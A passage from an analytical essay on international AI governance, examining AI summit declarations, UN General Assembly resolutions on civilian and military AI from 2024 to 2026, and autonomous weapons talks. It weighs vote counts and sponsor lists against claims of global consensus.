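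The Paris and New Delhi texts are vague about catastrophic risk but more specific on some other subjects. In Paris, nine countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, became founding members of a platform to fund and support AI in the public interest. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, took responsibility for an observatory on AI's electricity use, due to launch on 10 April. A government with no AI company and an unreliable grid could fairly regard these as the most concrete results of the summit series. Anyone who calls the later summits empty is partly judging them by the priorities of the countries that set the first agenda.

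Most of the summits' more definite promises are in separate texts that fewer parties signed than the main declarations. In Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks by a set deadline. Britain refused to sign the main statement in Paris but signed two narrower ones there. In New Delhi, companies and governments made voluntary commitments, including one to build tests of how well AI systems work in under-represented languages. Bletchley's most useful legacy was also separate from its main declaration. According to the government's account to the UK Parliament, the summit resulted in a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support further editions.

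At least 18 countries, including Kenya, Rwanda, Chile, India, Indonesia and Japan, signed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial, Paris and New Delhi declarations. The United States and China did not sign all four, because China left Seoul without signing and the United States refused in Paris. Both signed at Bletchley, among 28 countries, and in New Delhi, among 89, so a small meeting was not the only way to get them to sign the same text. Of those two declarations, however, only Bletchley's mentioned catastrophic harm.

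## The UN General Assembly's AI resolutions, from consensus in 2024 to a divided vote in 2026

All 193 UN members have a seat and a vote in the General Assembly, whereas a summit's host decides who may attend. An official who cites an Assembly resolution as the view of the international community therefore has a better case than one who cites a summit declaration. Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four major texts on civilian AI without a vote. In February 2026 the United States, which had led the drafting of the first text, demanded a vote on the members of a new UN scientific panel and lost by 117 to 2. The Assembly handles military AI in separate resolutions, on which it has held recorded votes.

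### Two resolutions in four months

The United States tabled its draft on 11 March 2024 with 54 co-sponsors. Three days later, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) released the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), in which the United States and those co-sponsors already claimed "broad consensus from Member States". They also urged other member states to join the at least 60 then sponsoring the text; 60 states are a little under a third of the Assembly.

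By 21 March, when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the list had grown to 123, with China on it. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) called the adoption "a historic step". Besheer (2024), in *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems*, reported for Voice of America that the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that countries could choose "as one united global community" to govern AI. The United Nations press summary *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that she also said her country had worked with over 120 others on a text that cements a global consensus.

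The wording those countries agreed on is more modest. In the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the preamble stresses "the urgency of achieving global consensus", and the last paragraph credits the UN system with helping to reach it. Both passages treat consensus as still to come. The Assembly encouraged states to write their own rules for AI and called on them to stop using systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law. The risks in the preamble include discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". The resolution contains no warning like Bletchley's of catastrophic harm or of losing control of a model, and it mentions advanced AI systems only once, in a clause on sharing information.

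China's resolution followed on 1 July. It dealt with capacity-building, the UN's term for the training, money, equipment and institutions a country needs to use or develop a technology on its own. The United States co-sponsored it, as China had co-sponsored the American resolution. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary and that the American one was "more general", according to the Associated Press report *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024).

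The sponsor lists show where each government's support came from. The table sorts sponsors into the UN's five regional groups and counts the United States, which belongs to none of them, with the Western group. It counts each state once, although the UN's records list a few twice.

| Regional group | Members | Sponsors of the US-led text | Sponsors of the China-led text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 22 | 39 |
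| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 37 | 39 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 15 | 18 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 29 | 27 |
| Total | 193 | 123 | 143 |

China's list of sponsors is longer by 20 states, 17 of them African. Elsewhere the two lists are nearly the same size. In the Western group, only Andorra and San Marino sponsored the American text but not China's. The lists differed far more when the drafts first appeared. The UN General Assembly record of the American draft lists 55 original sponsors, 31 of them from the Western and Eastern European groups. China's draft started with 28 sponsors, half of them African and none from either of those groups. Its early supporters included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. The Western states joined later, most of them probably as a courtesy or to return a favour.

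The two resolutions shared 104 sponsors, so the lists are hard to read as rival camps. Nineteen states sponsored only the American resolution, including India, the Philippines and Argentina, and 39 sponsored only the Chinese one, including Russia. A few of the differences between the lists have nothing to do with AI. None of the eleven UN members that then recognised Taiwan sponsored the Chinese resolution, though five had sponsored the American one.

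The remaining 31 states, all in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean, sponsored neither resolution. They include Mexico, Cameroon, North Korea and seven Pacific island states. The Assembly adopted both texts without a vote, so the record shows only that none of these 31 objected. The lists support the claim that about two-thirds of governments actively backed the first resolution and about three-quarters the second. They do not support the report in China Daily (2024), the Chinese state newspaper, of "over 140 countries saying yes" and a global consensus on AI governance. The 140 were co-sponsors, and the UN General Assembly entry for the resolution notes that it was adopted without a vote. Lederer's report went almost as far as China Daily, treating the two adoptions as evidence of widespread global support for American and Chinese leadership on AI. Bloomberg (2024)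 described the Chinese text as "largely symbolic" and one more round in a tug of war between the two governments.

### Who "the international community" is in the two texts

Both resolutions refer to the "international community" as a party with work to do, and neither contains a claim that it has agreed on anything. The phrase appears once in the American-led text, where the Assembly encourages "continued efforts by the international community" to promote research into AI's effects.

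The UN General Assembly's China-led resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) uses the phrase "international community" three times. The Assembly encourages the international community to increase financing and technical help for developing countries, and calls on it to foster good conditions for cooperation and to provide a fair business environment. The first use is hard to reconcile with the dictionary sense of all countries considered together, because in practice the countries that give money to developing countries are mostly those that have it, although the resolution also mentions cooperation among developing countries. Critics complain that speakers who use the phrase often mean a few rich countries. The 143 states that sponsored the resolution, most of them poor or middle-income, endorsed a use of the phrase that is close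 to that.

The third use was aimed at the United States. Both texts contain the words "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In March the Assembly named such an environment as an aim for companies, governments, universities and campaigners working together. In July it called on the international community to provide one. Ten days before the July adoption, the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu attacked the proposal in his remarks to reporters and said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. In the kind of contest Koskenniemi describes, China had taken a phrase from an American text, addressed it to the whole world, and used it against the United States on the day the Americans co-sponsored the July resolution.

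China did not get everything it wanted into the resolution. Fu said Beijing hoped to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, and called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". But the Assembly backed a central UN role only in "international development cooperation".

### The Global Digital Compact and Russia's amendment

In the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy, governments decided to create a scientific panel and start a worldwide dialogue on AI. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 pledges that world leaders adopted at a UN summit in New York on 22 September 2024. The Assembly adopted the Pact and its two annexes together, so few governments can have taken a position on the Compact alone.

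The negotiations had lasted 18 months. Towards the end, the chairs used a silence procedure, in which they circulate a draft and treat it as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline. Delegations objected several times, according to the IISD's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024), a Canadian research institute's bulletin on UN negotiations. On the morning of the summit, Russia proposed an amendment, co-sponsored by Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. It would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", and that UN bodies should avoid duplicating one another's work.

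The United Nations' *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations* summarises the debate. Russia's delegate complained that other states had refused to go on negotiating, told the Assembly that "no one is happy with this text", and presented the amendment as a defence of the Global South against the "collective West". But the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, which would drop it without a vote on its substance. Mexico seconded the motion, saying that Russia had never raised the amendment in the negotiations. Venezuela called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" that reflected Western arrogance. It passed by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against, and 28 members cast no vote. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a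 vote.

The 143 countries in the 143 to 7 vote chose to avoid voting on the amendment, which a government might want for several reasons. Mexico's delegate said that his country had also hoped to propose amendments on its own priorities, but preferred to keep the agreed text. Journalists and officials have often cited the result as though it measured support for the Pact, and the IISD bulletin described the 143 as voting against the amendment. The African Group did not speak for all its members either, as Sudan voted against the group's motion.

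Before the vote, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, warned that Moscow would leave the consensus if the Assembly did not accept the amendment, the German broadcaster DW reported. Afterwards he said Russia was distancing itself from both the Pact and the Compact, especially from passages on disarmament and on the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN's human rights office, according to the Russian state agency TASS. The next day he told the summit that Russia was not bound by provisions in its documents that lacked consensus, as Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024) reported. AI was not among the objections TASS listed, and Russia later put forward an expert for the AI panel. Argentina had not voted with Russia, but two days after the adoption its president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that his country dissented from the Pact.

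UN publications described the same event in three ways. UN Geneva's *World leaders adopt pivotal UN Pact for the Future* (2024) reported adoption by consensus "with a small group of just seven countries holding out". The United Nations' *Warning Inaction Could Create 'Dark Future', Delegates Urge Remaking Global Governance*, a press release from the following day, said member states had adopted the Pact "unanimously". António Guterres, the secretary-general, called the Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI. The first version is the fairest, though it counts opponents of a procedural motion as opponents of the Pact. The second is wrong, since a major government had announced in the hall that it did not share the consensus. Guterres's phrase is true only in the sense that every member took part in the process and none blocked the result. More exactly, no government asked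 for a vote on the Compact, and at least two rejected all or part of the package that contained it.

### The panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325

Setting up the bodies promised in the Compact took nearly another year. In November 2024 the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote.

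The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created two bodies with deliberately limited powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Assembly appoints on the secretary-general's recommendation after an open call. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must declare conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year summarising existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alongside another UN event, at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI. Both bodies cover only civilian AI. The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in its eighty-second session, which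 opens in September 2027.

The sponsors of the two bodies were pleased but disagreed about what they had gained. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its main aims, help with capacity and a real say in AI governance. Denmark, for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and said that the consensus "sends a strong signal to the world". *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's foreign ministry, described the adoption as "broad support from the international community". Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find.

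That same morning, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It argued that such cooperation duplicated UN work, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Yet it let the AI resolution pass, and the UN's summary of the meeting reports no American remark on it. Fear of isolation cannot explain this silence, since the delegation was willing to stand alone over a text it called pro forma. It may have thought the AI resolution's wording harmless, or Washington may not yet have settled its view. Either way, Spain's reading of the consensus went beyond the evidence, because less than six months later the United States, the world's leading AI power, would describe the same two bodies as beyond the UN's competence.

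### The vote of 12 February 2026

Guterres recommended 40 people. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, three UN bodies (the telecommunication union, the digital technology office and UNESCO) had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The list included two Americans, two Chinese and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. When it came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

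The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday quotes her as saying that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments. She also criticized the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel and said Washington would work with like-minded countries instead.

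Some of these objections are stronger than others. The panel cannot regulate anything, and its reports may not even recommend a policy. In 2024 the United States had itself sponsored a paragraph on the UN's unique contribution to global consensus on AI, but its policy changed with its administration. Still, resolution 79/325 provides for governments to reach "common understandings" on AI governance in 2027, so a state that wants no global governance has some reason to object early. The charge of authoritarian influence is weakened by the fact that the panel has as many American members as Chinese ones. The objection about transparency was partly right. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, but it did not oblige Guterres to explain why he had picked these 40 members from 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly could only accept or reject his list as a whole.

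Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the panel but had abstained because of "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. He said Neznamov had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as a single list, so Ukraine could not approve 39 and refuse one. Ukraine also associated itself with the EU's statement at the same meeting, which welcomed the panel's creation. Britain did not object to any member, but it urged the panel to agree and publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement, because the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence. The UN's summary gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia, which, like Ukraine, had sponsored the American-led resolution in 2024.

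Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", and Mexico also very much regretted it. The supporters knew they would win the vote, but a vote puts countries' divisions on record, and a panel that no longer has every country's backing loses some of its authority. Developing countries had a particular interest in that authority because the UN is where they have a voice in AI governance. Uruguay's delegate recalled the group's call for frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI's future. Iran and China made similar requests of the panel itself, and China asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

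Of the Assembly's 193 members, 117 voted for the panel, 2 voted against, 2 abstained and 72 had no recorded position. Support was 98 per cent of the yes and no votes, which are the only ones the Assembly counts, and 61 per cent of all members. Only about 1 per cent of members opposed the panel, but 37 per cent had no recorded position. That group of 72 was far larger than on the motion about Russia's amendment (28) and somewhat larger than in the vote on the former Soviet grouping (59). The last comparison suggests that many of the 72 were routine absences.

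At least 41 of the 72 states that cast no vote on the panel had sponsored a UN resolution on AI in 2024, since 162 states sponsored at least one of that year's two resolutions and only 121 took part in this vote. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so its statement of support covered more states than voted yes, even though the yes votes also included many of America's allies in Europe and Asia. Two of the group's members, Paraguay and Tunisia, voted no and abstained respectively. A bloc's statement is better evidence of what its active members negotiated than of what each member thinks.

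The vote is nevertheless better evidence of world opinion than the three adoptions on AI in 2024. It shows that a clear majority of all governments wanted the panel enough to vote for it over American objections, with Russia, China and most American allies on the same side. That alignment is unusual, and it contradicts any claim that the panel is a Western or an anti-Western project. It also means that the word "divided" could mislead. The Assembly split on AI in 2026 chiefly because one government, the United States, changed its mind and used its right to ask for a vote. If another state had asked for one in 2024, the Compact might well have drawn more than two votes against.

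### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, following the rule that one co-chair should come from a developing country and one from a developed one. Attendance counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Other accounts put the number of countries above 170. In a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write that all 193 member states "sat at the same table". All of them could have attended, but by CADE's count at least 30 did not. Even so, no earlier AI summit had drawn governments from so many countries.

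The United States sent no minister to the Dialogue, but Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave remarks on spreading the use of AI, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". Less than five months earlier, Lovelace had called the Dialogue an overreach. Attending was compatible with that criticism, since Washington gave up nothing by taking part and gained a chance to put its case. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, took nearly the opposite position, asking for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warning against a race to the bottom.

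Both were speaking at a meeting that could not adopt anything. Under Resolution 79/325, the co-chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary, while the search for "common understandings" is left to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. A co-chairs' summary is a report by two diplomats on what they heard. No delegation has to approve it or dissociate itself from it, and it binds no one. A negotiated text would have needed either a vote or the consent of every delegation, and after February nobody could count on American consent. But the negotiators chose a summary in August 2025, before the February vote, evidently because they preferred to hold one meeting without the pressure of negotiating a text.

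The summary lists what CADE calls "emerging areas of convergence", including closing the gaps between countries in AI, building skills and computing power, and protecting human rights and children. These reflect what the chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, heard, which is far from agreement among 163 delegations, so an official could not accurately quote the summary as the view of the international community. It can fairly serve as a guide to the subjects that came up most.

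The consultations beforehand may be better evidence of opinion, and they give reason not to treat governments as the whole international community. Over six months the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part, so the ranking is not a representative poll. But it suggests that the two resolutions of 2024, which had long passages on digital divides and short ones on danger, reflected the priorities of governments more than those of researchers, companies or campaigners. These other groups could speak in Geneva but had no say in the mandate. Natorski describes this as the normal pattern in AI diplomacy, where many kinds of organisation take part but states keep the power to set agendas and negotiate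 commitments.

The panel presented its first report at the meeting. Its co-chairs are Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that came out of Bletchley. They declined to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The United States cast one of the two votes against the panel in February. Its vote counted for as much as Paraguay's, but its refusal to be bound matters much more because it has most of the computing power.

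In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants saw the Geneva Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours a proposal from the meeting, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and smaller coalitions without creating a world regulator. It acknowledges that this could not impose binding limits on the United States or China, and predicts that other countries would benefit most, for example through common terms for describing risks and reporting incidents. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for a minimum of such compatibility by 2027.

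The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold consultations for governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. The agreed priorities will be the first text from this process to need governments' agreement since the United States voted against the panel.

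## Military AI: summit pledges against General Assembly votes

The Netherlands and South Korea have sought agreement on military AI by two routes. In 2023 they started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where governments may endorse a non-binding text. Since 2024 they have also sponsored resolutions in the UN General Assembly. On 1 December 2025, 167 states voted for the second resolution. Two months later, 35 states endorsed the text of the third summit, and ten more have since done so. Support for the two countries' project could therefore be put at almost nine in ten governments, counting votes, or fewer than one in four, counting endorsements.

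### The REAIM summits

More than 50 countries endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from the second, in Seoul in 2024. These figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute. The United States endorsed both texts, while China endorsed only the first. Neither country endorsed Pathways to Action, from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026.

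The reported number of endorsements at A Coruña rose over time. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, gave 35 of the 85 countries attending. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. At least 40 of the governments attending therefore did not endorse the declaration. Of the 45 endorsing countries, 32 belong to the UN's Western or Eastern European groups. The only African endorsers are Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal, and the only Latin American ones are Chile, Ecuador and Panama.

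The text contains 20 principles. Governments affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command and control. They stressed risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee these systems "where consistent with national security", a condition that each government interprets for itself.

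RSIS finds that the text contains two of the five main recommendations from an independent commission that the 2023 summit had set up to advise governments. These two cover respect for law and ethics, and national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The text omits a permanent forum for talks, a central network of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The last omission did not surprise RSIS, since nuclear-armed states resist any conditions on their arsenals. Three of those states, France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, are on the list of 45, and they might well have stayed off it if the text had included that recommendation.

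Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies and doubt about where the relationship was heading had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS connects the tension to fears that Washington might annex Greenland, the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating large technology companies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

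The list of endorsers offers some support for the first explanation. Five EU members did not endorse the text: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five had co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI a few months earlier, so they had no objection to the subject, and all five depend heavily on American protection against Russia. But Finland, Norway and Romania, which are in much the same position, did endorse it. The five may also have had more ordinary reasons, such as a slow approval process at home.

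Afina's explanation resembles the trade-off between breadth and content at the civilian summits, where the vaguest texts attracted the most signatures. The REAIM figures fit this explanation, since the more concrete text got fewer endorsements than the modest one from Seoul. But they cannot prove it, because the American government had changed its policy in the meantime and the organisers had postponed the summit from September 2025, which in RSIS's view made the process lose momentum.

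### Three votes on one day

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the one on military AI in general, Austria the one on autonomous weapons, and Mexico a new one on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The United Nations press summary *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the vote counts and lists the states that voted against.

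| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Cast no vote | Share of all 193 members in favour | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI (80/58) | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 87% | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 85% | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 | 61% | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

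The first resolution on military AI, 79/239, had passed a year earlier by 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had approved the draft by 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Seven fewer delegations voted in the final vote, on Christmas Eve, which probably explains why it received fewer votes in favor.

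The United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025. Before 2025, it had been among the most active governments on military AI. It endorsed the first two REAIM texts and, in November 2023, launched its own declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In the committee in November 2025, its delegation said that the new resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, *Arms Control Today*). Klare connects the vote to President Trump's aim of global dominance in AI. Three months later, the American delegation objected to the UN's scientific panel on much the same grounds.

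The resolution provided for a three-day exchange of views and a summary of it, neither of which imposes any controls. The United States objected to where such talks might lead, and it had some basis for that concern. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the secretary-general's report recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and that most of the governments that sent in views wanted more dialogue to develop some framework of rules.

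China did almost the reverse. It did not endorse the summit texts in Seoul or A Coruña, but it is not listed in the UN summary among the states that opposed the 2025 resolution or among those that abstained (Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia). China abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons the same day, so its delegation was present and almost certainly voted yes. It thus appears to have supported the Dutch and South Korean text at the UN two months before it declined to endorse the text of their summit series in A Coruña. One possible reason is that China prefers the UN as a forum for AI, as its ambassador said in 2024 when presenting China's own resolution.

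None of the 45 endorsers of the A Coruña text opposed the resolution or abstained on it, and at least 122 other states voted for it. Some of those states had never attended a REAIM summit, but the two acts also require different things of a government. A delegate already in the Assembly can cast a yes vote, and supporting further talks commits the government to nothing at home. To endorse the summit text, a government must decide to add its name to a list of things its own armed forces should do, usually after consulting the defence ministry. A yes vote is therefore easier to give and is weaker evidence of what a government will do.

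Bruun and colleagues note that the secretary-general's report records some governments' view that initiatives outside the UN, such as the summits, are useful but could fragment the field and undermine more inclusive work. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN track for the thin support at A Coruña, because the same two countries sponsor both processes and mean them to complement each other. Despite the sponsors' intentions, a government that had just voted for the resolution might reasonably have seen little need to endorse a second text on the same subject.

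The response to the secretary-general's request for views is another check on how much the votes mean. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. The resolution requesting them had received 159 votes in favour, so at least four in five of the governments that supported it made no submission. A similar request on autonomous weapons in 2024 drew submissions from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade. It follows that many of the yes votes on military AI came from governments that had not yet worked out a detailed policy.

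### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The talks that the resolution provided for took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to all states and to researchers, companies and campaigners. The United States did not attend, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Three weeks later it sent a speaker to the civilian Global Dialogue, also in Geneva, although it had criticised that body too.

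Participants discussed several examples, including the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April 2026. Many participants warned that such tools leave less time for human judgement, which raises the risk of unintended escalation and of civilian deaths. Many participants also insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

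Participants considered remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do next, though most thought more consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

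The majority of 167 secured a meeting, but one of the five opponents was absent and another rejected binding rules there. The Assembly can call a discussion over the objections of the United States and Russia but cannot make them take part or accept the result.

### Votes on single paragraphs

The United States, Israel, Iran and Russia requested separate votes on 14 paragraphs of the 2025 resolution on military AI, which was also voted on as a whole. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists the results in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

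India voted for the resolution but abstained on one paragraph of the preamble and on the first operative paragraph, in which the Assembly affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to AI in the military domain. *India's Explanations of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) gives the reasons. India holds that international humanitarian law, the law of war, governs armed conflict, and it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts". It added that human rights law was outside the committee's subject.

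The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, whereas human rights law generally allows lethal force only to protect life. If both apply, a government may have to justify an AI-assisted strike under the stricter human rights rules as well. The International Court of Justice has held since 1996 that human rights law does not cease to apply in wartime, so India is contesting a fairly settled point. But a lawyer would be wrong to cite India's yes vote as evidence that it accepts human rights limits on military AI, and could discover the mistake only by reading the paragraph votes and India's explanation.

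India was not alone. The Assembly adopted the operative paragraph by 145 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions, and the whole resolution by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The paragraph received 22 fewer yes votes, but most of that gap probably has little to do with law, because 20 fewer delegations took part in the vote on it.

Individual paragraphs drew less opposition than the resolution as a whole. Five states voted against the resolution, but only one voted against its paragraph on international law. The vote on another operative paragraph was 151 to 0, and none of the 14 paragraphs drew more than four votes against. The opponents apparently objected less to any one sentence than to the UN taking up the subject at all, which is consistent with the reason the American delegation gave.

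### Autonomous weapons

Every year since 2023, Austria has sponsored a resolution on autonomous weapons, which are systems that, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, lists Austria's 30 co-sponsors for 2025 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). About a dozen are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and others include Kiribati, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka. The list is much less European than the corresponding one for military AI.

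Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* records that the 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States went from yes to no, and Israel from abstaining to no. Bruun and colleagues attribute these changes to the new American administration, rising international tension and the two governments' objections to parts of the text.

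Support was also lower for the part of the resolution that came closest to a treaty. The first operative paragraph, which encouraged states to hold further exchanges, passed by 147 to 0, with 10 abstentions. The third, which called on the parties to a separate weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", passed by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. Attendance does not explain the difference, since 157 delegations voted on each paragraph. About nine governments supported further exchanges but not a step towards negotiation.

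The resolution came up again in autumn 2026, when Stop Killer Robots published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 163 may be the First Committee's count, which the campaign used in its 2025 title, or the Assembly's final one. Support has risen from 156 in 2025 if it is the committee count, and fallen from 164 if it is the final count. Either way, the American reversal has not led many other governments to change sides.

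The weapons convention named in the resolution, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has 128 members and works by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want. A group of experts under the convention has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and since 2024 its Dutch chair has maintained a draft that states revise at each session. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted more than 70 such states by September 2026 (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

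The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but major arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The members agreed only to further discussions, meant to develop new rules within two years, and left open whether those rules would be binding. A diplomat who took part complained that "the military powers" had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, the form a binding agreement under the convention would take, but said one was still possible.

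In its report on the 2025 vote, Stop Killer Robots said that the resolution failed to reflect the wish of "the majority of the international community" for urgent talks on a binding treaty. Huntington and Jacques described Western governments using such language to make their own preferences look universal, but here a campaign uses it against the United States, Israel and Russia. The wording is also more careful than most, because by adding "the majority of" the campaign acknowledges that the community includes those who disagree.

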